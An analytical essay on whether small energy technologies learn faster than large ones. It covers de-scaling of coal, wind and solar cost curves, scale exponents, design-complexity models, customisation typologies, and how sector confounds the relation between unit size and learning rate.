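Power plant units usually get larger over time, but this growth tends to start late. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, finds that larger units come after an often prolonged period of experimenting with many small ones. According to *Historical Diffusion and Growth*, coal power in the industrialised countries took about 50 years and more than 775 units to reach a tenth of its eventual maximum unit size. Hydropower took about 40 years and 3,500 units, and nuclear power only 10 years and 25 units. Much of the early experience with coal and hydropower, which analysts now place at the lumpy end, thus came from fairly small units.

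The choice between average and largest unit size can also affect the result. In 1973 the average new coal unit in these countries was about 400 megawatts and the largest was about 1,300. Using the largest would lower coal's predicted learning rate by a further 0.8 points.

The best year in which to measure unit size depends on the purpose of the regression. A regression meant for forecasting should use initial sizes, because a forecaster knows only the size of the first commercial units. To explain past learning, it would be better to use the size in use during each doubling and weight every doubling equally. This gives a lot of weight to early machines, because the first doublings take few units. Present-day size is the most convenient choice and probably the worst, since it is partly a result of the learning process. According to Healey, for example, early Swiss heat pumps were so large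 that they suited mainly office buildings, and smaller models opened up the market for homes.

### Tiny chips from enormous factories

Microchips are hard to classify under any of these definitions, but every forecast of computing costs for AI has to place them somewhere on the scale. In a footnote, Wilson asks whether the unit is the semiconductor, the chip or the computer. A chip weighs a few grams and draws between a fraction of a watt and about a kilowatt, which makes it one of the most granular products. However, a factory for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars and takes years to build, so manufacturers can't add capacity one chip at a time.

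One consistent rule would be to count the equipment that delivers the final service. Chips compute and solar modules generate electricity, so they count as units and the factories that make them do not. This rule is defensible, but it leaves out the chip industry's largest investment, the factory. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with electric cars. In *Building back better*, Wilson and colleagues put the unit cost of production lines for electric vehicles two to three orders of magnitude above that of the vehicles, so a technology that is granular for buyers requires lumpy investment by manufacturers.

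Chips are a useful test because their makers repeat the same steps an enormous number of times but make very few, very large investments, whereas frequent repetition usually goes with small investments. Computing has become cheaper extremely quickly, which suggests that fast cost decline doesn't require small investments by the producer, although chipmaking is only one industry and an unusual one.

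Using the transistor as the unit would not help. Chipmakers have made transistors cheaper largely by making them smaller, so the size of a transistor at any date reflects how far the technology has already come and could hardly be an independent cause of that progress.

### What errors in size do to the slope

If analysts misjudge unit size at random, the fitted line becomes flatter than the true one. Errors spread the points out horizontally without changing their learning rates, so the same vertical difference stretches over a greater apparent range of sizes. When the errors are unrelated to true size and to the learning rate, the expected result is

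estimated slope = true slope × (1 − e²/s²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the error and s is the standard deviation of the measured sizes, both in orders of magnitude. For the *Joule* sample, s is about 2.8, calculated from the slope, R² and the spread of the learning rates. If the typical error is one order of magnitude, the estimated slope is 87% of the true one, so the published slope of about 1.6 points implies a true slope of 1.8. If the typical error is two orders of magnitude, the true slope is slightly more than 3. Random errors shrink the estimated slope, so uncertainty about units might seem to strengthen the case for small size.

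That argument fails if the errors depend on the learning rate. By the time analysts decide what the units are, they usually know which technologies quickly became cheap. Suppose size has no effect, but an undecided analyst records unit sizes as ten times too small for every technology with an above-average learning rate and ten times too large for every technology with a below-average rate. With the spread of rates and sizes in the *Joule* data, these errors alone would produce a slope of about 0.9 points per tenfold change in size, more than half of the published figure. A tenfold error is also small compared with the 5.5 orders of magnitude between a solar module and a solar park.

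There is no sign that either 2020 team chose its units this way, and for a gas turbine or a washing machine there is little choice of unit. There is more choice for modular technologies such as solar power and batteries, whose rapid cost decline was well known by 2020. One safeguard would be to have someone who has not seen the learning rates assign the sizes. Another would be to repeat the fit with modules, systems and parks in turn, matching the costs to the unit each time.

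## Separating learning from the economies of building bigger units

Choosing units carefully fixes only the horizontal axis of the 2020 charts. The learning rates on the vertical axis have a related weakness, because most researchers measure experience in megawatts. Cumulative capacity is the number of units built multiplied by their average size, so it rises when an industry builds more units or bigger ones. Bigger units bring unit scale economies, which don't come from practice. For example, a spherical tank with twice the volume needs only about 59% more steel if its walls stay equally thick. When researchers plot a learning curve against megawatts, they include such savings in the learning rate.

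### One cost history, two learning rates

In the coal power data that Healey compiled for most of the twentieth century, cumulative capacity doubled 7.2 times but the cumulative number of units only 3.1 times, because new units became some 32 times larger. The learning rate is 13% per doubling of capacity and 34% per doubling of units. Both calculations use the same costs, but the second spreads the decline over fewer doublings. (The unit counts printed in the paper, 2,134 and 3,334, would amount to less than one doubling. The two learning rates fit 3.1 doublings much better, so the error is probably in the counts.)

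Neither figure isolates learning. Suppose that cost per megawatt falls both with the number of units built, N, and with unit size, S:

C ∝ N^(−b) × S^(−a)

Here b reflects learning and a reflects unit scale economies. If S grows in proportion to N^g, cumulative capacity grows in proportion to N^(1+g). The learning curve then has a steepness of

- b + ag against the number of units
- (b + ag) / (1 + g) against capacity

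The first expression adds the whole saving from size to the effect of learning. The second is a weighted average of b and a, so it overstates learning if a is larger than b and understates it if a is smaller. When units stay the same size, g is zero and both expressions reduce to b. For coal, g is about 1.3, so scale economies get 57% of the weight in the capacity curve and learning gets 43%. Counting units instead of megawatts only partly separates learning from scale economies, because the costs still include the savings from size.

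### Taking size out of the costs

Healey's remedy, de-scaling, corrects the costs using an estimate of unit scale economies from other research. The estimate is a scale exponent, the percentage change in cost per megawatt when unit size rises by 1%. For coal, the base value is −0.15, which means that doubling a unit's size lowers its cost per megawatt by about 10%.

The correction then proceeds year by year. Suppose the average new coal unit grows from 100 to 120 megawatts while the cost falls from $1,000 to $950 per kilowatt.

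1. The scale ratio is (120/100)^(−0.15), or 0.973.
2. The increase in size alone would therefore have cut the cost by $27.
3. The cost actually fell by $50, which leaves $23 for everything else.
4. The de-scaled cost is $977, and repeating these steps for every year gives a de-scaled cost series.

Healey fits four learning curves to each technology, plotting both original and de-scaled costs against capacity and against units. He recommends the curve of de-scaled costs against units because it accounts for size on both axes. The table gives some of the resulting learning rates.

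| Technology | Original costs, capacity | Original costs, units | De-scaled costs, capacity | De-scaled costs, units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 13.4% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 13.6% |
| Wind, Denmark | 7.9% | 18.4% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| Wind, United States | 4.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Solar modules | 22.6% | 30.3% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Combined-cycle gas | 4.5% | 4.5% | −1.3% | −1.6% |
| Liquefied natural gas | 4.4% | 8.5% | −4.6% | −3.8% |
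| Heat pumps, Switzerland | 13.8% | 11.7% | 24.8% | 21.4% |
| Geothermal, United States | 28.6% | 26.2% | 35.4% | 32.6% |
| Median of all 16 series | 6.5% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

Adjusting for unit size lowers the median learning rate by about two thirds on either measure of experience. Over 20 doublings of units, a learning rate of 9.3% would reduce cost to 14% of its original level, while 2.9% would reduce it to 55%. For heat pumps and geothermal plants, the adjusted learning rates rise because their units shrank. They became cheaper despite losing scale economies, so other causes must have contributed more than the original curve suggests.

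With an exponent of −0.15, the growth in coal unit size would by itself have cut construction costs by about 41% between 1913 and 2000. Costs in Healey's data fell by only 24%, so all other factors combined made coal plants more expensive. The de-scaled learning rate is still positive because the curve is fitted to all 58 observations, and costs fell for decades before they rose.

### Borrowed exponents

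De-scaling is only as reliable as the exponent it uses. For nuclear power, Healey found 14 estimates of it, ranging from −0.75 to 0.145. Across that range, the effect of doubling a reactor's size runs from a 41% cut in cost per megawatt to an 11% increase.

The medians are uncertain because they depend on the assumed scale economies. If every technology has the strongest scale economies in the literature, the median de-scaled rate against units is 1.5%. With the weakest, it is 12.9%. This is higher than the 9.3% found before de-scaling because several of the weakest exponents imply that bigger units cost more per megawatt. For Danish wind turbines, the de-scaled rate ranges from 7% to 40%.

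Healey also repeated the exercise with the exponents he considered most reliable, which gave a median learning rate of 6.2%, about a third below the original. That set's 13.5% learning rate for American nuclear power must be wrong, because construction costs in the series rose eightfold and the adjustment for size could account for only about 8%. The same number appears elsewhere in the paper for reactors across the industrialised countries, so it may be a copying error. I still trust the direction of the correction for most technologies, but not its magnitude.

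Regressing cost on experience and unit size together would avoid borrowed exponents. Healey tried this at a reviewer's suggestion, but the result was inconclusive. Size and experience had grown together, with a correlation above 0.9 in many of the series. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error for each effect is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and at 0.95 it is 3.2 times as wide. Most of the series also have fewer than 30 yearly observations. If an industry builds bigger plants every year, we cannot tell from its records how costs would have changed if it had kept building the same plant.

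Exponents from other studies avoid this problem only if those studies compared plants of different sizes built at about the same time. Some did, but Healey read other exponents off graphs or calculated them from two data points. He warns that some of the graphs may not control for other causes of cost decline.

### A newer attempt to estimate both effects

*Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (Pratama, Gidden and colleagues, 2025) estimates learning and scale economies from the historical series. Its model relates cost to the number of units built, the size of each unit and the number of units per project, with a "knowledge gap" penalty for enlarging units too fast. Each doubling of the number of units lets the industry enlarge its units by a certain number of megawatts, and any growth beyond that limit brings no saving.

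For onshore wind, the learning rate drops from 8.9% per doubling of capacity to 4.7% per doubling of units once the model separates out size. For large solar installations, it drops from 27.3% to 22.1%. For coal, it rises from 7.6% to 14.1%, because switching from megawatts to units raises the rate by more than removing scale economies lowers it. This rise is consistent with Healey, and the final figure is very close to Healey's 13.6%, but both analyses use the same American cost history, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

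Other results seem to have the same problem that made Healey's regression fail. When two variables rise together, large effects in opposite directions can fit the data about as well as small ones. For offshore wind, the model combines a learning rate of −27.5% with a saving of 47.5% for each doubling of turbine size. For nuclear plants before 1967, the learning rate falls from 21.1% to −11.7% when the model includes reactor size, with a saving of 42.6% per doubling. Pratama and colleagues attribute the offshore result partly to farms moving into deeper water further from shore, which plausibly raised costs but has little to do with learning. They acknowledge that their learning term still includes the effects of regulation, research spending, resource depletion and the growth of factories.

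### Coal plants and solar factories

Engineers can also split a cost into its physical parts and calculate how much each part contributed to the decline. Wilson and colleagues cite two such studies to contrast the savings from larger units with those from larger factories. They claim that larger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power, but the source they cite does not support that figure.

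*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) uses a scale exponent of −0.183 from a regression by the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose. With this exponent, larger units alone would have reduced construction cost per kilowatt to 58.5% of its 1908 level by 1970, while the actual cost fell to 20.5%. Larger units therefore account for about half of the fall in dollars, or a third in proportional terms. Dividing 58.5 by the actual fall of 79.5 gives 74%, so the published claim may come from mistaking the fraction that remained for the fraction saved.

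Construction is also only one part of the cost of coal power. McNerney and colleagues calculate that the total cost of generation fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970. Better thermal efficiency accounts for 55% of that fall, running plants for more of the year for 26%, and cheaper construction for 12%. Larger units therefore explain only about 4% to 6% of the fall in the cost of electricity through their effect on construction costs. They may have contributed more by making efficient designs worthwhile, which this calculation would not capture. The exponent is also uncertain, since it comes from units built between 1960 and 1980, and Joskow and Rose's estimates range from −0.454 to 0.199 depending on how they group the plants.

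The solar figure is more reliable. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) built a cost equation from variables such as module efficiency, silicon use, wafer area and factory output. Between 2001 and 2012, the typical factory grew from about 13 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, and module cost fell from $4.08 to $1.08 per watt. Larger factories account for 36% of that fall, but only 8% of the much larger dollar fall between 1980 and 2001, and 11% of the total fall from 1980 to 2012.

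These shares depend heavily on the cost equation. An earlier breakdown by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, nearly six times the share found by Kavlak and colleagues for the same product and years. Nemet let every cost vary with factory size, while Kavlak and colleagues exclude materials, which were between 43% and 69% of the total.

### Time windows and mixed components

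Learning rates depend heavily on the period studied, partly because unit size changes over time. Wilson warns that experience curves are likely to mix learning with scale economies when their data include years of rapid growth in unit size. Those years follow a formative phase of small units and can come up to two decades before the industry's fastest growth. A curve fitted to the years of rapid growth in unit size may therefore predict later costs poorly.

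Healey's coal data cover the whole sequence. From 1936 to 1973, when units were growing fastest, the learning rate was 25% per doubling of capacity, or 9% after de-scaling. It was negative before 1936 and after 1973. Flue gas desulphurisation, one of the two strongly negative outliers in the *Science* charts, had a rate of −27% from 1969 to 1986 but 15% from 1986 to 2005. Its makers had enlarged the equipment almost immediately, without a long formative phase, and design faults in full-scale units may have raised costs. In a data set that started in 1986, this technology would not be an outlier.

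Researchers who avoid prices still have to choose which cost to measure. For geothermal power, Healey's learning rate is 29% and Pratama and colleagues' is −96%. Healey's is based on the cost of American electricity per kilowatt-hour up to 2005, and theirs on investment per kilowatt of capacity. A plant that runs for more hours a year produces cheaper electricity even if it costs no less to build, so the two rates measure different things.

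Even a consistent cost series usually combines components whose costs fall at different rates. Suppose that half of a product's initial cost falls by 20% with each doubling and the other half never changes. The first doubling cuts the total by 10%. After ten doublings, the part that falls makes up only a tenth of the total, so the next doubling cuts the total by only 2%. Wright's law describes such a product badly, although it may fit several doublings well enough to look convincing.

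Fuel has usually made up 50% to 65% of the cost of generating electricity from coal. McNerney and colleagues find no long-term trend in the price of coal over some 130 years and conclude that this price sets a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal-fired electricity. Coal plants could therefore become much cheaper to build without making their electricity much cheaper. Solar power has no fuel cost, which gives it an advantage over coal in any comparison of electricity costs, whatever the size of its units.

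### Does the size relationship survive?

Wilson and colleagues found that de-scaled rates still correlate with unit size (R² = 0.33), and Healey's published tables allow a rough check. Without American nuclear power, whose de-scaled rate of −118% would dominate the result, the remaining 15 series give an R² of 0.32 when unit size is the geometric mean of its first and last values. For the same series, the original rates against capacity give 0.28. Unit scale economies therefore do not seem to produce the correlation, which removes one of the more serious objections to it. Healey co-wrote the *Science* article, so the close match is not independent confirmation.

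The correlation depends on a few technologies, though. Without the remaining nuclear series and flue gas desulphurisation, R² falls to 0.23 (p-value about 0.12) and the slope from 4.5 to 2.8 points per tenfold change in size. Only solar power, wind power and heat pumps have units smaller than 10 megawatts, and both wind series have lower de-scaled rates than coal. Geothermal power, with units of tens of megawatts, has the highest rate. Twelve series with this much scatter are compatible with either a strong effect of size or no effect.

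De-scaling removes the savings that lumpy technologies get from bigger units but keeps the savings that granular technologies get from bigger factories. For solar modules, the figures from Kavlak and colleagues imply that factory size accounts for about a fifth of the proportional fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. Removing it would lower a learning rate of 20% to about 16%. Solar's rate would still be well above those of most large technologies, but nobody has made the same correction for other granular technologies.

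Whether to separate learning from unit-size economies depends on the question. If small units allow mass production, factory savings are a mediator and belong in the total effect of small size. By the same reasoning, large technologies became cheaper partly because their units grew, so a comparison of their past costs should include those savings. Forecasts should separate the two, because units can't keep growing indefinitely. Pratama and colleagues assume onshore wind capacity will grow eightfold by 2050 but expect turbines to become only about 50% larger, and they project a cost decline of just 15%, from $1,425 to $1,213 per kilowatt.

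## Theories of why small units might learn faster

Unit scale economies do not seem to produce the link between small units and high learning rates, so if the link is causal, it must have another mechanism. The most obvious candidate is repetition, since an industry that builds thousands of small units gets more practice than one that builds a few large ones. Some engineers argue that this practice can replace the savings from building larger units.

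### One large plant or a thousand small ones

*Small Modular Infrastructure* (Dahlgren, Göçmen et al., 2013) argues that learning in mass production generally matches the capital cost savings from larger units. Dahlgren's doctoral thesis, *Rescaling Capital* (Columbia University, 2014), gives the calculation. Engineers often assume that the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power 0.7, so a plant N times larger costs N^0.7 times as much, and its cost per megawatt falls as N^(−0.3). If a manufacturer instead makes N small units, with a learning rate of 20%, the cost of the latest unit falls as N^(−0.32).

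The two routes reduce cost per megawatt by nearly the same amount. With N = 1,000, the large plant costs 12.6% as much per megawatt as the original small unit, and the thousandth small unit costs 10.8% as much. But a buyer of all thousand small units also pays for the expensive early ones. Their average cost is 15.9% of the first unit's, so the whole set costs about 26% more than the large plant. The total costs become equal only at about 50 million units. Dahlgren's formula for total cost includes the extra cost of the early units, as a factor of about 1.5, but the thesis bases its conclusion on the exponents alone. A buyer who arrives after others have paid for the early units avoids most of this extra cost.

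The tie also depends on the chosen exponents. Published scale exponents mostly lie between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, a thousand small units cost 2.5 times as much as the large plant, and at 0.8 they cost 37% less. The learning rate matters as much. With an exponent of 0.7 and a learning rate of 11%, the small units cost three times as much as the large plant, but at a learning rate of 30% they cost half as much as the plant.

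Dahlgren also disputes a common explanation of the savings from size, that a bigger tank needs less steel per litre. This is true only if the walls stay equally thick. To withstand the same pressure, a tank with twice the diameter needs walls twice as thick, so the amount of steel grows in proportion to volume. Where the structure's own weight matters, it grows faster than volume. Dahlgren attributes the observed savings mainly to costs that hardly depend on size, such as design work and control equipment. A manufacturer can spread the cost of design work just as well over many small units as over one large one.

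Klaus Lackner, Dahlgren's supervisor and co-author, compares the cost of car engines and power plants. A car engine of about 100 kilowatts costs around $10 per kilowatt, while a simple thermal power plant with a 100-megawatt generator costs around $1,000 per kilowatt, although both turn fuel into mechanical work with similar efficiency under ideal conditions. But a car runs for perhaps 5,000 hours in its lifetime and a power plant for about 200,000, so the hundredfold gap shrinks to two- or threefold per hour of service.

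The 20% learning rate comes from Dahlgren's own survey of published rates, not from the repetition argument. The survey counts a technology as small if one unit serves fewer than 100 consumers and as large if one unit serves more than 10,000. It leaves out wind turbines, which fall in between. The 41 rates for small technologies average 20.5% and the 26 for large ones average 10.8%, a gap of 9.7 points (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14). The survey has the same weaknesses as the later ones, including disputed entries for large technologies. It lists learning rates of 21% for nuclear power and 13% for flue gas desulphurisation, whereas both have strongly negative rates in the *Science* charts.

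Repetition alone cannot explain this gap. Small units go through more doublings to reach a given capacity, but repetition does not increase the saving from each doubling. If repetition were the only mechanism and every technology followed Wright's law from its first unit, learning rates would show no trend with unit size.

### Shorter cycles and cheaper failures

Like Lovins, Dahlgren expects makers of small units to apply new lessons sooner, and adds that they can adopt outside inventions gradually. Summarizing the 2013 paper, Sweerts and colleagues add that these makers can more easily scrap a bad design early. These are plausible reasons for faster progress per year, but it is less clear whether they also mean faster progress per doubling.

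Suppose that lessons from each plant become available only L years after work on it begins, and that cumulative production x grows at a steady rate g. Builders then benefit only from the production of L years ago, which is x e^(−gL), and cost follows

C ∝ (x e^(−gL))^(−b) = e^(bgL) × x^(−b)

The delay makes every plant more expensive but leaves the exponent b, and therefore the learning rate, unchanged. For example, if cumulative production doubles every three years and lessons take nine years to reach builders, builders are always using lessons from three doublings earlier. At a learning rate of 20%, their plants cost about twice as much as they would without the delay.

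A delay in learning flattens the curve at the start. If an industry begins its first hundred plants before it has learned anything from the first one, it goes through more than six doublings without any benefit. A delay also flattens the curve when growth accelerates, and steepens it when growth slows and the industry has time to apply earlier lessons. If delays are long, learning rates should be low during a construction boom and higher afterwards. Flue gas desulphurisation fits this pattern, since its learning rate was negative before 1986 and positive afterwards. Coal plants do not, since their learning rate was positive while units were growing fastest and turned negative after 1973, although later plants also needed more pollution control equipment.

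Forgetting has a similar effect. Dahlgren notes that experienced staff may leave during the long gap between large projects. If know-how fades at a constant yearly rate, steady growth in production again leaves the slope unchanged, and only slowing or interrupted orders flatten it. A steady programme of large plants should therefore avoid much of the problem. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Abhishek Malhotra, an innovation researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told Roberts that the centralised and continuous nuclear programmes of France and South Korea achieved some cost reductions, though smaller ones than solar power. Samadi, however, reports an estimated learning rate of −17% for France, which contradicts this.

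Cheap failures would raise the learning rate if they allowed the number of experiments to grow faster than production. Suppose a technology has a learning rate of 10% when experiments grow in proportion to output. If experiments grew as output to the power 1.5, the rate would be 14.6%. But over 20 doublings of output, experiments per unit sold would have to rise a thousandfold. Cheap experiments may well matter for a few doublings early on, but they seem unlikely to explain a high learning rate that lasts for decades.

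### Design complexity

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, derive the learning rate from the structure of a design. They treat a technology as a set of n components, which can be parts or steps in a process. Changing one component affects d components in total, counting itself. Innovation is blind trial and error:

1. The innovator picks a component at random.
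2. All d components that depend on it get new costs, also at random.
3. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the innovator keeps the change. Otherwise the old design stays.

If d = 1 and new costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that an attempt succeeds is proportional to the current cost, and each success halves that cost on average. As the cost falls, each further success therefore tends to take more attempts. This produces Wright's law, with cost falling in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

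Interdependence makes successes much rarer, because a good change to one component may spoil the others. Once every component costs a tenth of its maximum, one attempt in 10 succeeds if d = 1, one in about 220 if d = 3, and one in about 15,000 if d = 6. Cost still falls as a power of the number of attempts, but with the exponent

b = 1/(γd)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. If γ = 1 and attempts grow in proportion to production, the learning rate is 50% for d = 1, 21% for d = 3 and 11% for d = 6. Unit size is not in the formula, and the number of components does not affect the eventual slope, so a product with thousands of loosely connected parts can improve as fast as one with ten.

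Size could still matter if larger machines are more interconnected. In the line fitted to the *Joule* data, the learning rate falls from 19% at a kilowatt to 9% at a gigawatt. With γ = 1, this corresponds to d rising from a little over 3 to about 7, so interdependence would only have to roughly double while size grows a millionfold. That is plausible, but showing that it happens would require measuring d across many technologies.

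The model also includes an effect of repetition that simple learning curves omit. Cost falls slowly at first, before settling into a power law, and this initial period lasts longer for designs with more components. With γ = 1 and d = 3, the formula puts its length at about one attempt for every ten components, though in simulations it lasts longer than predicted when d is large. If a plant has 10,000 components and each plant built allows one attempt, the measured learning rate after 300 plants would be about 5%, although it would eventually reach 21%. A maker of millions of small devices would be long past this period. The charts could therefore show a higher learning rate for small units even if every technology had the same eventual slope.

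If this is right, learning rates should depend on how many units an industry has built. Sweerts and colleagues found little or no relation between learning rate and installed capacity, but capacity in megawatts is a poor substitute for a count of units.

When some components are more connected than others, the components that improve slowest eventually make up most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. Cost fell fairly steadily when four components shared the slowest rate of improvement. When only one component was slowest, cost stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and two runs with the same design could follow very different paths. If some real technologies behave like this, a learning rate estimated over a few doublings may depend more on chance than on the technology's design.

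The model is difficult to test because γ is hard to measure independently and may differ between technologies in ways that hide or imitate the effect of d. The value of d depends on whether the analyst lists whole systems, such as the fuel system of a car, or individual parts. Designs also change over time, and engineers do not search blindly. The model is defined in terms of attempts at innovation, but analysts have to substitute production, research spending or time. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge all these problems and suggest comparing many technologies in the hope that differences in γ average out.

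### Complexity and customisation

In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Malhotra and Schmidt combine design complexity with the need to adapt a technology to each place or user. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and placed the technologies on a grid with three levels of each factor. The review covered 12 technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

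| | Standardised | Mass-customised | Customised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex** | Type 3 | Type 3 | Type 3, e.g. current nuclear plants, biomass with carbon capture |
| **Design-intensive** | Type 2 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| **Simple** | Type 1, e.g. solar modules | Type 2 | Type 3 |

Type 1 technologies should have the highest learning rates and Type 3 the lowest. Tobias Schmidt of ETH Zurich told Roberts that one way to judge complexity is to ask whether changing one component forces changes to others. A phone can take a larger battery of the same voltage without other changes, but a wind turbine with much longer blades may collapse unless engineers redesign the rest of it. This test is essentially an informal way to estimate d in the earlier model.

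Customisation slows learning because knowledge gained in one place may be useless in another. Biomass plants burn different fuels in different regions, and builders insulating old houses encounter different kinds of walls. How much this lowers the learning rate depends on how the number of variants grows as the industry expands. If an industry serves ten distinct markets of equal size and each learns only from its own experience, every market is a little over three doublings behind the world total, but its learning curve is just as steep. If every new site is different, experience with site-specific work never builds up, and the cost of that work doesn't fall as the industry grows.

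Even standardised hardware needs some local work. Klemun's *Effects of hardware and soft features on the performance evolution* separates a technology's physical features from "soft" ones, such as wages and task times, which can vary between locations after the product has left the factory. The two interact because hardware design also affects installation costs. This is one reason to place solar modules and complete rooftop systems in different squares of the grid.

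Unit size and the typology often predict the same thing, since nuclear plants are large and complex and solar modules are small and simple. Their predictions differ for home insulation and wind turbines. Projects to insulate old houses are small, so unit size predicts fast learning, but they need a lot of customisation, so the typology predicts slow learning. For wind turbines, Malhotra told Roberts that early models had many different designs adapted to local conditions, and that manufacturers later developed standard platforms with small local adaptations. Turbines also grew larger over those decades, so the typology would predict a rising learning rate from standardisation, while unit size would predict a falling one. The newer worldwide estimates in Samadi's review are lower than the older ones, which favours unit size, unless the greater complexity of larger turbines outweighed their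 standardisation.

In *Technology Life Cycles in the Energy Sector*, Huenteler and colleagues analyzed patents filed between 1963 and 2009 and found that innovation in solar power followed the pattern of mass-produced goods, while innovation in wind power followed that of complex products and systems. This supports the idea that the two industries learn in different ways, but a comparison of only two technologies cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of size.

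Schmidt added in the interview that most of the innovation in solar modules took place in manufacturing, which has hundreds of steps. His unpublished work with Malhotra and Lynn Kaack suggested that high learning rates require a fairly complex manufacturing process. A stone axe is simple and standardised, but its maker soon runs out of steps to improve. The model of McNerney and colleagues doesn't predict this, because it lets costs fall towards zero however few steps there are. Real products contain materials that cost something, so a product with few steps probably reaches its minimum cost sooner. Costs may fall fastest for simple products that are complicated to make, and a grid with only two dimensions leaves out manufacturing complexity.

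The typology's main weakness is measurement. Malhotra and Schmidt call for researchers to characterise technologies on both dimensions in a systematic and replicable way, which implies that their own placements fall short. Anyone who places solar and nuclear power in the typology already knows which became cheaper, so hindsight could influence the placement, as it could with unit size. Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2023), in *Projecting future costs of direct air capture for deep decarbonization*, asked experts to rate the components of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. No one yet knows how quickly these components will become cheaper, which limits hindsight about them, but not about the mature technologies used for comparison.

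### Technologies whose features shrink

Some products improve because the features inside them get smaller, even if the products themselves stay the same size. When a chipmaker reduces the width and length of a transistor by 30%, about twice as many fit on the same area of silicon. If processing that area costs the same as before, the cost per transistor halves. If cumulative production of transistors doubles three times in the meantime, a learning curve would show a learning rate of 21%, although the whole saving came from making the transistors smaller.

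Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies that improved greatly in cost and performance before commercial production began. They identified three mechanisms, all driven by research and development: creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. These improvements are hard to explain with any theory in which progress comes from making and selling units. They also suggest that the high learning rates of some products owe more to physics and research budgets than to production experience.

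This mechanism applies only where smaller features perform as well or better. Shorter blades reduce the energy a wind turbine captures, so turbine makers have made blades longer. Jeffrey Funk, one of the two researchers, has also written about technologies that benefit from greater size, and Dahlgren cites him among those who attribute the savings from larger equipment to its ratio of surface to volume. On this view, whether a technology benefits from being smaller or larger depends on its physics, and small size has no general advantage.

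Dahlgren's survey allows a rough estimate of how much electronics contributes to the apparent advantage of small units. Nine of its 41 small-technology rates are for memory chips, calculators, disk drives and similar products, and they average 26%. Excluding them lowers the average for small technologies from 20.5% to 19% and narrows the gap with large technologies from 9.7 to about 8 percentage points. If shrinking features matter mainly in those nine cases, they explain only a little of the gap in this sample.

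### What an analyst may control for

Analysts should control for a factor in these theories only if it is a confounder and not a mediator. Each factor could be either, depending on why it correlates with unit size.

| Factor | A mediator if | A confounder if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of design cycle | Smaller units take less time to build and test | Licensing or cautious customers set the pace at any size |
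| Design complexity | A smaller version needs fewer interdependent parts | The job requires a machine that is both large and complex |
| Customisation | Factories can finish small units before delivery | The site determines both the size and the design, as with dams |
| Competition | Cheap units let more firms enter the market | Household products attract many firms for other reasons |
| Shrinking features | Making the unit smaller is what shrinks its features | Handling information allows both small devices and tiny features |

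The entry on competition is based partly on a newsletter article about the typology, Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* It points out that a conventional nuclear plant costs billions of dollars, which keeps competitors out and weakens the pressure to save money. Competition also reduces profit margins, so prices can fall faster than costs, and many learning rates are based on prices.

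Chemical reactors show how size can cause complexity. The heat from a reaction grows with the vessel's volume, but the wall area through which it can escape grows more slowly, so doubling the diameter doubles the heat that must pass through each square metre of wall. Dahlgren notes that large reactors generally need internal heat exchangers for this reason, while small ones may not. Complexity is a mediator here, so comparing only equally complex reactors would hide a real benefit of small size.

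Nuclear plants are a harder case because part of their complexity comes from the radioactive fuel, which requires shielding and containment even in a small reactor. Schmidt told Roberts that small modular reactors would ideally move nuclear power from the worst corner of the grid towards its centre. That hope depends on complexity being largely a mediator.

Suppose that adding complexity to the *Joule* regression reduced the effect of unit size from 1.6 points per tenfold change to zero. If complexity is a mediator, shrinking a product tenfold would still raise its learning rate by 1.6 points, because the smaller version is simpler, but if complexity is a confounder, shrinking the product would not change the rate.

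Controlling for a mediator can also introduce a new error. Among equally complex technologies, a small one must be complex for some reason other than size, such as strict safety rules. If those rules also slow cost reduction, small technologies will look worse in this comparison than they are. It is therefore not safe to include every available variable in a regression by default. A better test would take one product designed in two sizes and count how many parts each change affects in each version.

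## Technology age, sector, subsidies and missing failures

Small and large technologies also differ in their customers, their age and how governments treat them. Each of these differences could create a link between unit size and learning rate or hide one.

### Sector

The sector averages from Sweerts and colleagues (20% for the 18 technologies that use energy, 14% for the 11 that store it and 10% for the 12 that supply it) allow a direct comparison between sector and size. The variation among all 41 rates splits into a part between sectors and a part within them:

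1. The overall mean, weighted by the number of technologies, is about 15.5%.
2. The squared distance of each sector's mean from 15.5, multiplied by the number of technologies in the sector, adds up to about 750.
3. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 10, 7 and 6 points within the three sectors. The squared deviations within sectors therefore add up to about 2,700.
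4. The share of the variance between sectors is 750/3,450, or 22%.

Sector and unit size each account for about 22% of the variation in learning rates. Because the inputs are rounded, the true share for sector could be from about 16% to 29%. Even so, a forecaster who knows only whether a technology uses, stores or supplies energy can predict its learning rate about as well as one who knows only its size in megawatts.

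These are largely the same 22%, because the technologies that use energy also tend to be the smallest. If household goods have high learning rates because of competition rather than size, sector is a confounder that exaggerates the benefit of small units.

Learning rates can fall with unit size across sectors even when size has no effect within any of them. Suppose the typical unit is 1 kilowatt for technologies that use energy, 100 kilowatts for those that store it and 100 megawatts for those that supply it. If every technology had its sector's average learning rate, a regression on all 41 technologies would still show the learning rate falling by about 1.1 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, compared with the published 1.6.

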